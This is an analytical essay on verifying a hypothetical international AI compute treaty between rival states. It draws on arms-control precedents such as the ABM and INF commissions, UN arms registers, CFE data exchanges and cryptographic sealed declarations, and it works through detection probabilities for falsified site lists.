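In 1973 and 1974 the United States saw signs that a radar from the Soviet SA-5 anti-aircraft system was tracking ballistic missiles. The ABM Treaty banned testing air-defense radars "in an ABM mode", because a country might otherwise turn its anti-aircraft sites into a national missile defense. The Americans raised the matter in the commission. The Soviets denied any such test and said the treaty let them use these radars for safety and measurement at test ranges. The Americans saw the activity stop soon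 afterward.

The Soviet Union had admitted nothing, and the United States had not revealed how it knew about the radar. The complaint may have ended the activity, although the Soviets may have just finished their tests. The two governments later agreed on a statement about what counts as testing in an ABM mode, according to Pavel Podvig's *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000).

The commission had no such success with a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which the United States detected in July 1983. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, because one covering the interior could help guide a missile defense. The American commissioner told his Soviet counterpart that the radar was a violation, according to The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. The Soviets replied that it was for tracking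 spacecraft. By December 1986, a Soviet official had conceded in an internal note that the radar broke the treaty.

Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official, thought the commission was the wrong place for such a case. He called it "a technical forum to deal with ambiguities" and said the problem was violations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The foreign ministers took over, and the U.S. State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* shows them discussing whether the Soviets could dismantle the radar and perhaps put a space facility on the site. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported that the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told parliament in October 1989 that the radar was an open violation.

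Publicity had made a settlement harder. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* said the dispute had become a matter of "face", with the Americans insisting on an admission that the Soviets refused to make. Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, adds that the Reagan administration had played down the commission from 1981 to 1985, while public accusations of cheating made useful talks harder. But the Soviets also had more to lose at Krasnoyarsk. They could easily switch off the SA-5 radar, but correcting the Krasnoyarsk violation meant tearing down an enormous building in view of American satellites.

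State A could stop a forbidden training run as quietly as the Soviets stopped using the SA-5 radar. Its rival might see power use fall and treat the issue as resolved, but State A could still have the partly trained model.

### Links with international inspectors

Two governments can also check each other first and let an international agency rely on part of their work. The United States and the Soviet Union planned to do this with chemical weapons. In September 1989, while the Chemical Weapons Convention was still being negotiated, they signed a memorandum in Wyoming on exchanging data and visits. They began with general figures on their stockpiles and visits to storage, production and destruction sites. In 1990 they also agreed to cut their stockpiles to 5,000 tonnes each under mutual inspection. In 1994 the United States and Russia exchanged more detailed data and inspected some of the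 sites to check it.

Article IV of the CWC allows such arrangements. The OPCW, the treaty's inspection agency, must limit itself to checks on stockpiles that complement those in a bilateral agreement if its Executive Council finds that the agreement meets three conditions. The agreement's verification rules must be consistent with the convention's, it must give enough assurance of compliance, and its parties must keep the agency fully informed. The agency may also monitor how the two states carry out their agreement.

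The OPCW could never use this provision for the two largest stockpiles. The 1990 agreement did not enter into force, so the agency had to do all the verification itself. American officials also questioned whether the data Russia provided in the earlier exchange, in 1994, were complete.

Argentina and Brazil made a more lasting arrangement. Both had built uranium enrichment plants in secret, and in the late 1980s their presidents visited each other's plants. In 1991 the two countries created ABACC, the joint agency that now takes part in the talks on Brazil's submarine fuel. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants for the agency, under a commission with two members from each country. Since 1994 the IAEA has worked alongside ABACC under a four-party agreement. The IAEA uses ABACC's findings and tries not to duplicate its work, but must also take its own measurements and reach its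 own conclusions.

Other countries have given the arrangement some credit. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, tightened its conditions for selling enrichment technology. Buyers normally needed an additional protocol, which neither Argentina nor Brazil had, but the group accepted a regional inspection arrangement like theirs instead. The suppliers could rely on the IAEA's independent checks as well as the two countries' assurances. Neither country has nuclear weapons, though, so ABACC has never had to inspect the kind of military program that the superpowers wanted to hide.

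### The case for keeping others out, and the case against

A two-state channel limits the number of people who learn a secret. It also lets a government raise a suspicion before it is ready to make a public accusation. But written rules can't guarantee privacy. In 1975 the Soviets complained about American press reports of alleged violations, and in 1978 they objected when the US government published a paper on SALT compliance.

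Reciprocity also encourages restraint, because each side must follow the rules it demands of the other. From 1973 the United States used shelters of about 2,700 square feet to keep weather off its Minuteman missile silos during construction. The Soviets said the shelters blocked their satellites' view. The Americans insisted the shelters were legal, but cut their size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979. The United States also complained about Soviet concealment, including a large net over a test silo, which the Soviets eventually removed.

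Limiting nuclear inspections to the United States and the Soviet Union had a further advantage, because both governments already knew how to build a warhead. An inspector from a country without nuclear weapons might have learned something dangerous. This argument is weaker for AI, because a rival whose inspectors saw a secret training method could save years of research and would have the chips to use the method. Inspectors from a small neutral country might pose less risk, provided they kept the secret.

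The main objection to a two-state channel is that other countries must trust a result they cannot check. From 2013 the United States accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty with its 9M729 missile. Russia first denied that the missile existed and then said the missile complied with the treaty, according to The Moscow Times (2018). NATO leaders unanimously backed the American charge in December 2018. They had access to allied intelligence, but countries outside the alliance had no inspection report and had to choose between two governments' accounts.

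The two governments could publish an agreed finding, or let an agency review their work as the CWC's drafters intended. Both remedies require the two governments to agree, but third countries would need them most during a dispute. Third countries might also suspect the rivals of ignoring each other's violations to protect a wider deal.

A private channel is also vulnerable when relations between the two states break down. *U.S., Russia Discuss INF Disputes* (Reif 2016) reports that the INF commission met in November 2016 to discuss compliance, its first meeting in 13 years. That meeting made no progress, and the commission met once more in December 2017 (Congressional Research Service, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*). The United States left the treaty in 2019. Russia postponed a meeting of New START's commission in November 2022, three months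 before it suspended the treaty.

An international agency could not have forced its way into a Russian missile base either. But it would still have had its own staff and records, and other members could have kept asking questions after the United States and Russia stopped talking.

### Two vetoes over AI

Any country may join the draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues, but the United States and China start as the only members of its Executive Council, which sits above the technical body that coordinates the checks. The council needs consensus to act, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can adapt the rules quickly and that neither power would rely on anyone else's verification. Each would therefore run its own inspections, building on its intelligence agencies, and the technical body would have to give both everything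 it learned.

The two powers would also control other countries' AI projects. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve any training run between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP in writing before it began. A tariff dispute between Washington and Beijing could therefore stop a French laboratory's run. France could recommend changes to the treaty, but the council could ignore them and amend the treaty without France's consent.

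Suppose State A and its rival hold the two council seats, and the rival files a complaint alleging a forbidden run at one of State A's six classified sites. State A must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. At the rate assumed earlier, its classified chips could complete three runs of $10^{24}$ FLOP before the first deadline and ten before the second. If the explanation doesn't convince the rival, the rival can request a challenge inspection, or short-notice access to a suspected site. State A would have to grant access within 24 hours of the council's approval, but approval requires consensus, so State A could block the inspection with its own vote.

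The draft cites the CWC as its model for challenge inspections, but the CWC has the opposite default. Under the CWC, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it, so the accused state cannot block it alone. Under the AI draft, State A could also veto a finding that it had broken the agreement. State A's rival would still have its own intelligence and the right to respond with sanctions or, as a last resort, sabotage or a military strike. Denying the accused state a vote on inspections of its own sites would be a simple fix.

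The draft does more to stop a member from withdrawing. A state must give 12 months' notice, compared with three months under New START, and must give up or disable its large AI clusters before it leaves. Scher and colleagues admit that enforcing this would be difficult. They mention that remote switches could let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters. A military that depended on those clusters would probably see the other state's switch as a weapon.

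### Computing beyond the two states

If State A and its rival signed a treaty with no other members, their inspectors could not enter data centers in allied countries. The INF Treaty's negotiators faced this problem because the United States kept some of its missiles in Western Europe. An agreement printed in Tractatenblad (1988), the Dutch treaty series, allowed Soviet inspections in Belgium, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Britain. Belgium needed both this agreement with the United States and an exchange of notes with the Soviet Union, according to the Belgian Chamber of Representatives (1988).

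Those arrangements covered American missiles at known bases. AI computing is harder to assign to one government, because private companies own most of it and rent it across borders. Suppose a company from State A rents 50,000 H100-equivalents in an allied country. State A could truthfully declare all 40 of its own sites and leave these chips out. The chips could complete a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP in 58 days, possibly for State A's intelligence service. A treaty could count every chip that a state's agencies and companies control, wherever it is, but inspectors would still need the host country's permission to check.

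Taiwan would need a separate arrangement, since it makes most of the world's AI chips and China does not recognize its government. Scher and colleagues suggest modeling it on Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear safeguards. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

The ally may also have its own classified chips. It could train a model above the limit and give State A a copy without State A breaking any rule on training. New START addressed a similar problem by banning transfers of long-range nuclear weapons to other countries, but it exempted existing cooperation, which let the United States keep supplying Britain with Trident missiles. An AI treaty would have to ban receiving forbidden models as well as supplying them, and State A would probably ask for an exemption for its closest intelligence partners.

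## Reporting military holdings only as totals

Countries outside a two-state deal need their own figures, or they must rely on what the two rivals choose to tell them. Since the early 1980s, governments have set up several systems in which many states report every year on their armed forces or arms trade. The two United Nations systems and the Arms Trade Treaty mostly collect totals, such as the number of tanks a country imported. Two European agreements, the Vienna Document and the treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), have states list weapons by unit and place. A total would be the easiest figure for State A to publish, because State A would not have to mention any of the six classified sites.

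### The UN Register of Conventional Arms

The UN General Assembly created the Register of Conventional Arms in December 1991, after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, to give governments early warning of dangerous arms build-ups. By 31 May each year, UN members are asked to report how many weapons they exported and imported in seven categories: battle tanks, armored combat vehicles, large artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles and their launchers. Since 2003 they have also been able to report small arms. Reporting is voluntary, but 175 states have reported at least once, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs estimates that the Register covers about 90% of the world's arms trade by volume. Anyone can read the reports online.

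The Register mainly records transfers. Governments may also report their military holdings and the weapons they buy from their own factories, but few do. Of the 70 states that reported for 2022, only 12 included holdings and only four included domestic purchases, according to Wezeman and Wezeman in *International transparency in arms procurement and military expenditure as confidence-building measures*. A country that imports its tanks therefore reveals more than one that builds them. An AI chip register with the same gap would reveal State A's chips if it bought them abroad, while a rival with its own chip factories could leave its chips unreported.

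Transfers have an advantage over holdings because two governments know about each one, so in principle anyone can compare the exporter's return with the importer's. *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers* (Holtom, Mensah and Nicolin, 2022) gives an example in which public returns helped. Ukraine reported that it had delivered tanks, artillery and small arms to Kenya in 2007. The next year, pirates seized a ship carrying more weapons on the same route, and investigators concluded that at least some of the arms had gone on to South Sudan. Because Ukraine's figures were public, Kenyans could argue openly about what their government had done.

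Often there is nothing to compare. Four of the ten largest arms importers of 2018–22 (Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Egypt and Pakistan) filed no return for 2022, and Saudi Arabia has never filed one. Exporters' returns can be incomplete too. The United States listed 44 combat aircraft for 2022, but Wezeman and Wezeman found public evidence of at least 17 more, including 12 for Qatar that neither government reported. Reporting was already incomplete in 2014, when IPS's *U.N. Prepares for Overhaul of Arms Trade Reporting* quoted a UNODA official, Daniël Prins, as admitting that from year to year "we don't receive the complete picture".

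Even a complete total can be uninformative if it omits the types of item counted. China and Russia report how many weapons they exported in each category but not which types. Russia reported exporting 12 combat aircraft to Vietnam in 2021 without naming the model, while Belarus specified that the four it exported to Serbia were MiG-29s. A bare count of AI chips would have the same problem, so State A would have to report its total in H100-equivalents or list its chips by model.

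### Military spending and the Arms Trade Treaty

The General Assembly set up its report on military spending in 1980 to help governments agree on cuts. No cuts followed, and according to UNODA's *Military Expenditure* the purpose gradually became building trust. Governments choose among four forms: a detailed breakdown, a simpler one, a single figure for the whole military budget, or a "nil" report for states that spend nothing. UNODA and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) train officials to fill in the forms from budgets their governments have already published, so many of the reports probably contain little that is new. The states that others most want to know about often don't report. Four of the five largest spenders (the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia) did not report for 2022.

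The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, legally requires its parties to report their arms exports and imports every year. China is a party, but the United States and Russia are not. Article 13(3) lets a state leave out "commercially sensitive or national security information". It also lets governments report either the transfers they authorized or those that actually took place, which is bound to produce mismatches. If an exporter licenses 100 armored vehicles in 2024 and delivers 40 that year, it may report 100 and the importer 40 without either breaking the rules.

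A state can also restrict its whole report to the treaty's members and secretariat. Of the 72 governments that had reported on 2024 by October 2025, 22 did this, including China, Brazil and Nigeria (Stohl and Bramlett 2025, *Ten Years of ATT Reporting*). Another 15 published a report but indicated that they had left something out. So slightly fewer than half of the reports were public and apparently complete.

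The omissions show what governments consider sensitive. Poland left out its donations to Ukraine and its own imports in certain categories. The Netherlands disclosed that it had sent F-16 aircraft to Ukraine but not how many. Russia did the reverse with Vietnam. Confidential reports made up 8% of the total for 2015, 35% for 2020 and 30% for 2025, according to *Status of Reporting* by Nijs (2026) of the treaty secretariat.

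### Who reports

The table shows how many states reported under the two UN systems, and what share of required Arms Trade Treaty reports had arrived by each year's members' conference. The latest UN figures come from UNODA's *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026) and *Note Verbale MILEX Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026), and the earlier ones from Holtom and colleagues and from Wezeman and Wezeman. The Arms Trade Treaty figures come from Nijs.

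| Reports filed in | UN Register | UN military spending report | Arms Trade Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2000s, at the peak | 124 | 81 | Not yet in force |
| 2021 | 41 | Between 30 and 46 | 54% |
| 2023 | 70 | 62 | 58% |
| 2024 | 71 | 58 | 57% |
| 2025 | 75 | 66 | 64% |

Counts vary by a few between sources. For 2024, for example, UNODA gives 65 and 57 in its yearbook. By late August 2026, the Register had received 72 returns for the previous year, and the Arms Trade Treaty had received 70 of the 115 reports due, or 61%. The treaty, which legally requires reports from 115 states, had therefore received about as many as the Register, which asks all 193 UN members to report voluntarily.

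The Register's decline looks worse than it was. In 2000–2003, 59% of returns came from states with no major transfers to report, and by 2020 only 10% did. These shares imply that the number of returns reporting major transfers fell from about 50 to under 40. The treaty's overall reporting rate also understates how reliably its older members report. The ATT's *Working Group on Transparency and Reporting Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026) gives a rate of 68% for 2024 reports as of March 2026, but 83% for the 61 states that have owed reports since the first year. Many of the newer members have no national system for controlling arms exports, so they may lack the records they need to report.

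An AI reporting system might avoid some of this nonreporting, because few countries have large amounts of computing capacity and those that do can afford the paperwork. But the system would depend much more on each country's participation. If State A and two others held most of the world's AI chips and one of them stopped reporting, a large share of the chips could go unreported even if most other countries took part.

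### Reports by unit and place

European governments have exchanged far more detailed data. Under the Vienna Document, which they adopted in 1990 and last updated in 2011, members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) describe their land and air forces to each other once a year. They list units down to the brigade or regiment, with each unit's peacetime location, authorized number of troops and main weapons by type. They also share budgets and plans for new weapons. The public does not see the data. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) points out that the commitment is political rather than legal.

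In 2023, 51 of the 57 OSCE states sent their information. Russia explained its refusal in a statement circulated through the OSCE (2025) by saying that its data would inevitably reach states that were not complying themselves. The German Federal Foreign Office blames Russia for the fact that the document has not been updated since 2016.

The CFE treaty of 1990 combined similar data with legal limits. It allowed NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact up to 20,000 battle tanks each between the Atlantic and the Urals, and also capped armored vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Every year each state reported its holdings unit by unit, with locations. Inspectors could visit a unit and compare what they found with the reported figures, although the hosts could keep them out of some sensitive places. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and left in November 2023, and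 the NATO members then suspended the treaty.

The breakdown made the inspections worthwhile because inspectors could check a reported figure in one visit. If a country reported 31 tanks in a regiment and inspectors counted 40, they would know the declaration was false. If the country had reported only a national total of 3,000, counting 40 tanks in one regiment would not have shown whether that total was accurate.

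### What a total is good for

Other governments can still hold a state to a published total. If State A reports 400,000 H100-equivalents under a cap of 420,000, it has claimed on the record to be in compliance, and a defector or a leaked document could later prove that claim false. New START's three public totals served the same purpose for readers outside the two governments. Successive totals also show trends, so if State A's figure rises by half in a year, its neighbors can ask why before the next report.

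Checking the total is much harder. Suppose State A declares 400,000 H100-equivalents but has 440,000. Each site that its rival finds and measures raises the minimum State A must own, but the rival can't prove the declaration false until that minimum passes 400,000. It would have to measure 91% of everything State A owns, including most of the secret part. To prove that State A had broken the cap, it would have to measure more than 95%. If State A had declared a list of sites and their capacities, finding one site with more chips than listed would be enough to prove the declaration false.

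An overall total can also stay the same while the mix changes. State A could move 50,000 H100-equivalents from commercial work to its intelligence service, nearly doubling the classified program, and still truthfully report 400,000.

### Finding the sixth site by subtraction

State A could deal with that last problem by publishing a separate total for its classified sites: 60,000 H100-equivalents at six sites. Its rival has already found five of them and estimates from satellite images and power lines that they hold 45,000. The rest is arithmetic:

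$$60{,}000 - 45{,}000 = 15{,}000.$$

State A did not disclose the site's location or capacity, but the rival now knows that a sixth site exists and roughly how large it is. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, the site needs about 21 megawatts, so analysts can narrow their search to secure buildings with a power supply of that size.

The estimate for the sixth site is less precise than the estimate for the five known sites. If the estimate for the known sites could be 10% too high or too low, they hold between 40,500 and 49,500, so the sixth holds between 10,500 and 19,500, an error of 30% either way. The calculation is also useful to the rival only if State A's total is honest, and the rival has no way to check that.

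Comparing totals from successive reports can also reveal roughly what a new site holds. If State A opens a seventh site between two reports and its total rises from 60,000 to 80,000, the new site probably holds about 20,000, unless the older sites changed too. Publishing exact totals every year therefore reveals more than each total does on its own.

State A can make the figure less precise in several ways. The table treats the rival's estimate of 45,000 for the five known sites as exact.

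| Method | What State A publishes | What the rival can infer about the sixth site | Cost to verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact total | 60,000 | 15,000 | None |
| Range | 50,000 to 75,000 | 5,000 to 30,000 | State A can add 15,000 without changing its entry |
| Rounding to the nearest 20,000 | 60,000 | 5,000 to 25,000 | State A can add almost 10,000 |
| One-year delay | 60,000, as of last year | 15,000, a year ago | A year's growth stays hidden |
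| Merging secret and open sites | 400,000 | Between nothing and 32,000, if estimates of the open sites may be off by 5% | State A can shift chips into secret work |

The extra 15,000 that the range would hide could complete a training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP in about 193 days. Whether that matters depends on the treaty's limits. If the treaty capped classified capacity at 75,000, the range would show compliance as well as an exact number, because its upper end is the cap. If the cap were 65,000, State A could publish the same range whether or not it was in breach. Negotiators who want to use ranges should therefore set the boundaries at the legal limits.

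Rounding protects a steady figure better than a growing one. When State A's entry jumps from 60,000 to 80,000, readers know that the true number has just passed 70,000. Delaying publication helps protect things that move, such as a shipment of chips, but a data center will still be in the same place when the figure comes out.

Merging hides the sixth site best, because a small error in measuring the 340,000 H100-equivalents at open sites is larger than the sixth site's entire capacity. Merging fails if State A also reports its open sites separately, or if its companies announce their capacity precisely.

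### Chips, power, spending and training runs

Chips are the most promising AI quantity to report as a total, because a cap on computing capacity would use the same unit. They also allow the cross-check that the UN Register was meant to provide. A few companies make most advanced AI chips, and the country that exports them can report how many it ships to State A. If exporters recorded delivering 450,000 H100-equivalents and State A reported holding 400,000, State A would have to show that the other 50,000 were resold, broken or scrapped. The comparison would miss smuggled chips and chips that State A made itself, so states would have to report domestic production, which the Register does not require.

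Electricity use is easier to observe from outside, but it is a less accurate measure of computing capacity. State A's classified sites could add capacity by switching to more efficient chips without changing their reported 84 megawatts.

Spending would be the simplest total to collect but the least useful for a limit, because governments count salaries, buildings and research differently, and an army that rents commercial computing may spend little on chips. A spending total can still show that a program is growing, and governments have sometimes accepted disclosing one for secret work. Since 2007, American law has required the government to publish the total for its main intelligence budget, but not how the agencies divide it.

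The number of large training runs is the total closest to what a treaty might want to limit, but it is the hardest to check, because exporters and power companies can't observe individual runs. The chip total allows a rough check on overreporting. With 60,000 H100-equivalents, State A's classified sites could complete at most seven runs of $10^{26}$ FLOP in a year, so a report of ten would contradict its chip figure. But a state that wanted to cheat would report too few runs, which this check cannot detect. Blurring the number also works poorly, because the difference between no runs and one may be the most important fact in the report, and any range that hides it makes the figure nearly worthless.

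No government is known to report such totals for its military AI to other states. The nearest examples are civilian. The EU's 2023 energy efficiency directive requires operators of larger data centers to report their energy use, but exempts centers that serve only defence or civil protection. A US executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about large computing clusters and training runs, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The AI treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would go well beyond totals by registering every large cluster and its location.

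As a smaller first step, the General Assembly could invite states to add a figure for military AI spending to the remarks attached to their UN spending reports, where UNODA already encourages them to mention military space spending. *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) argues for trust-building measures on military AI modeled on the Vienna Document, both inside and outside the OSCE region. If governments also copied the Vienna Document's unit-by-unit lists, the figures would be much easier to check, but State A would have to name all six of its classified sites to every other participant.

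## Sealed declarations that can be opened later

State A could give a rival a sealed declaration, which is a full list of its 40 sites that the rival cannot read yet. The list would commit State A from the first day to a location and a capacity for every site, including the six classified ones. State A would then reveal the entries one at a time over several years, and the rival would be able to tell if any had been changed. If the treaty collapsed in the second year, the rival would have read only the entries revealed by then. The rival would benefit even before the first entry was revealed, because State A would have to commit to its account without knowing what the rival had found out.

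### Custodians and envelopes

A trusted custodian can keep a declaration sealed without mathematics. When paramilitary groups in Northern Ireland gave up their weapons, an independent commission kept a record of the arms. It finished its work in 2011 but did not give the record to the British and Irish governments, because some armed groups were still active. It left the record with the US State Department, and the two governments can have it released when they consider it appropriate, according to the Irish government's news service, MerrionStreet.ie.

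The paramilitary groups cannot stop a release, so this kind of escrow is hard to evade. But State A would have to find a custodian it trusted with the coordinates of six secret sites, and foreign spies would have a strong reason to target that custodian.

During the talks on the CFE treaty, researchers looked for a way to leave sealed data with the other side. *Two techniques for verifying conventional reductions*, a 1989 article, described an "envelope scheme" meant to minimize data exchanges. The physicist Richard Garwin proposed an electronic version in *Verification of Limits on Conventional Forces in Europe (CFE)* (1990). Each battalion would send the other side an encrypted list of its tanks and other limited weapons every day. Inspectors would pick a battalion, get the key to its list and compare the list with the weapons in the field. Each battalion would have its own key, so opening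 one list would not open the others.

Garwin also wanted to put a numbered tag on every weapon. If the first 23 weapons inspectors came across were all on the list, the inspectors could be 90% confident that the battalion's true holdings were within 10% of the declared figure. To guard against codebreakers, a battalion could delete part of the encrypted text before sending it. The other side could then never recover the list from the remainder, even with the key, but could use the remainder to check a list the host supplied later.

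### How a commitment works

Modern cryptography does the same job with a commitment. State A writes an entry $m$, such as the coordinates of a site and its capacity of 10,000 H100-equivalents. It then picks a random number $r$ and computes

$$c = H(m, r).$$

$H$ is a hash function, a public procedure that turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash or digest. Many modern hash functions produce 256 bits, or 64 characters. State A gives the rival $c$ and keeps $m$ and $r$ secret. To open the entry, State A hands over $m$ and $r$, and the rival runs the hash function on them itself. If the result is $c$, State A has not changed the entry.

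The commitment hides $m$ because a good hash function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If State A left out $r$, however, the rival could find $m$ by hashing every possible entry. Suppose a map of State A has 150,000 squares, and each entry gives a square and a capacity of up to 20,000 H100-equivalents, rounded to the nearest hundred. There are only about 30 million possible entries, and a laptop could hash them all and find the match within minutes. If $r$ is a random 256-bit number, the rival would have to try about $10^{77}$ values of $r$ for each possible entry.

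A longer random number gives even stronger protection. The US National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) gives an example with 1,024 random bits and a 160-bit digest. For any possible entry, many random numbers would produce the same digest, so even unlimited computing power could not identify the real entry.

The commitment also binds State A, which could change an entry unnoticed only by finding another entry and random number with the same digest. Two texts that share a digest are called a collision, and finding one for a 256-bit function by trial and error takes about $2^{128}$ attempts. If each of State A's 400,000 H100-equivalents could test 10 billion texts a second, the search would take nearly three million billion years.

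A flaw in the hash function could make cheating much easier. The National Research Council used SHA-1, then a US government standard, as its example and reported no known deficiency in it. In 2017 researchers published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 digest. A state that had secretly found a way to do this earlier could have prepared a true and a false version of an entry, sealed their common digest and later opened whichever version suited it.

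Using two hash functions reduces the risk that a country could alter a sealed declaration undetected. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, designed a system that places an American digest and a Russian one side by side, so that neither country has to trust the other's standard. To change an entry, a cheat would need a collision that worked for both functions. But if either function leaked information about the entry, the rival could read it from that function's digest. Combinations designed to keep entries secret as well as prevent changes would be safer.

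### Opening one entry without the rest

State A could hand over 40 separate commitments, or it could combine them in a hash tree. The tree hashes the commitments in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single digest, the root, remains. For four sites,

$$\text{root} = H\big(H(c_1, c_2),\, H(c_3, c_4)\big).$$

To open the fourth entry, State A supplies $m_4$, $r_4$, $c_3$ and $H(c_1, c_2)$. The rival computes $c_4$ and then the root. If this root matches the one State A handed over at the start, the entry was in the original list. The rival learns nothing about the other three sites.

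State A could add 24 dummy entries to its 40 sites to fill a tree of 64. Opening one entry would then take six extra digests, and the rival would know only that State A had at most 64 sites. State A could also publish the root, which would stop it from giving different lists to different countries.

### From warhead lists to North Korea

The National Research Council wanted to solve a timing problem in arms control, which usually starts with totals and moves on to details as trust grows. Totals are the easiest figures to falsify. By the time two governments trust each other enough to exchange details, they have lost the chance to check the earlier years. In 1995 the United States proposed a confidential exchange of warhead inventories, and Russia declined to discuss the draft.

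The study suggested that the two sides exchange sealed records of their warheads early. Each record would list a warhead's serial number, type, date of assembly, status and location. The two sides would open small samples of the records, and might open all of them years later to compare them with what they had learned from inspections and satellites. A state would have to decide at the outset whether to lie, without knowing what evidence the other side might gather in the following decades.

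Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, took up the idea as a way to get reluctant states to declare early. Philippe, Glaser and Felten applied it to North Korea in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019). The United States wanted a complete declaration of nuclear and missile sites, but North Korea had reason to fear that such a list would help the United States plan an attack. The three researchers pointed out that North Korean diplomats could bring the root of a hash tree to the talks on a piece of paper.

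The tree covers all of North Korea with a grid of 151,200 points about a mile apart, each with its own entry. Perhaps 100 to 200 entries would describe a site, and the rest would record that nothing was there. The United States could then name any point, and North Korea could prove what it had declared there without revealing anything about the other points.

Each entry also opens in stages. The outer layer gives the facility's type, coordinates and status, and a random number from each side. The inspectors' number proves that North Korea made the seal after receiving it. The outer layer also contains the digest of an inner layer, which lists the warheads, missiles, uranium and plutonium at the site. North Korea could open the outer layer while diplomats were planning a visit, and the inner layer just before the inspectors arrived. Until the inspectors arrived, North Korea would freeze production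 and move nothing, while satellites monitored the sites for movement between them.

State A could put the location of a data center in one layer, its capacity in another and its use in a third that it might never open. Perry and Zhukov's system is more flexible because the owner can open any field of a record in any order. State A could reveal the capacities of all its classified sites without their locations. The rival could then check that the capacities added up to the published 60,000, but it could not check the individual figures.

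The system designed by Perry and Zhukov's team keeps a sealed history of each warhead, with a new record whenever someone moves or repairs it. Every record contains the digest of the one before, so the owner can't rewrite the history later. But this link also means that opening one record can reveal information about the previous one. In one example, the United States opens a record to show that it carried out maintenance at its Pantex plant in Texas. Russia can then work out that the previous record was made when the same warhead was marked inactive at the same plant. The team showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

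UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, has suggested a version that needs no treaty partner. A government that had promised to limit its deployed missiles would seal a list of its silos. A public random number generator would choose some of the silos, and the government would display them to satellites to show that they were empty. No government is known to have used a cryptographic seal in an arms treaty.

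### Two false entries out of forty

Suppose that State A has understated the capacity of two of its 40 sites. The rival opens some entries at random, and inspectors visit those sites and notice any false figure. If $N$ entries include $M$ false ones and the rival opens $n$, its chance of finding at least one false entry is

$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-M}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}.$$

The fraction is the share of possible draws that contain only true entries. For 10 openings it is $(30 \times 29)/(40 \times 39)$, or about 56%, so the rival has a 44% chance of catching State A. The table also shows the chance if only one entry is false, and how many of the six classified sites the draw would expose on average.

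| Entries opened | Chance of finding at least one of two false entries | Chance of finding a single false entry | Classified sites exposed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 25% | 1.5 |
| 20 | 76% | 50% | 3 |
| 27 | 90% | 68% | 4 |
| 40 | 100% | 100% | 6 |

The simpler formula used earlier for missile inspections gives 40% for 10 openings and 64% for 20. It works well for ten missiles out of several hundred, but it understates the chance of detection when inspectors open a large share of the list.

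Most of these openings would be wasted on sites that the rival already knows about. If State A declared its 34 unclassified sites publicly and sealed only the other six, and both false entries were among those six, opening three of them would have an 80% chance of catching at least one false entry. That is slightly better than opening 20 of all 40, and it exposes the same number of classified sites on average.

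A clean result does not settle whether State A is honest. The National Research Council gives a formula that also accounts for what the rival believed before the inspection. If the rival thought there was a 50% chance that State A had falsified two entries, 20 clean openings would raise its confidence in the list from 50% to 80%. If its confidence had started at 90%, it would rise to 97%. Two officials with different initial beliefs could therefore see the same results and reasonably disagree about whether to stay in the treaty.

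### Clauses the treaty would need

The treaty would have to specify when State A opens entries. If State A opened ten new entries a year, the whole list would be open in four years, but it might prefer to link openings to progress on the agreement. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Blueprint for the Peace Race* (1962) suggested something similar for general disarmament, with each country dividing its territory into zones and inspectors entering more of them as disarmament advanced.

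How the entries are chosen matters even more. Philippe and colleagues expected that North Korea might want to choose the order itself and begin with sites already known. If State A did the same, it could open all 34 open sites before the rival saw a single classified one. A random draw is fairer, but it must take place after State A has handed over the seal. Otherwise, State A could put its false entries where the draw would miss them. For the draw, each side could commit to a secret number, then both could reveal their numbers and use the sum to select the entries. Neither could steer the result, although the treaty would need a penalty for a side that saw the other's number and then refused to reveal its own.

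State A might also refuse to open an entry that it had falsified. The rival could not then demand to inspect the site, because its location would still be sealed. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that an agreement can treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. The treaty could also count every refused entry against State A's cap as a very large site, say 20,000 H100-equivalents. Allowing a few refusals without penalty on security grounds would be a mistake, because if State A had two, it could use them on its two false entries and never be caught.

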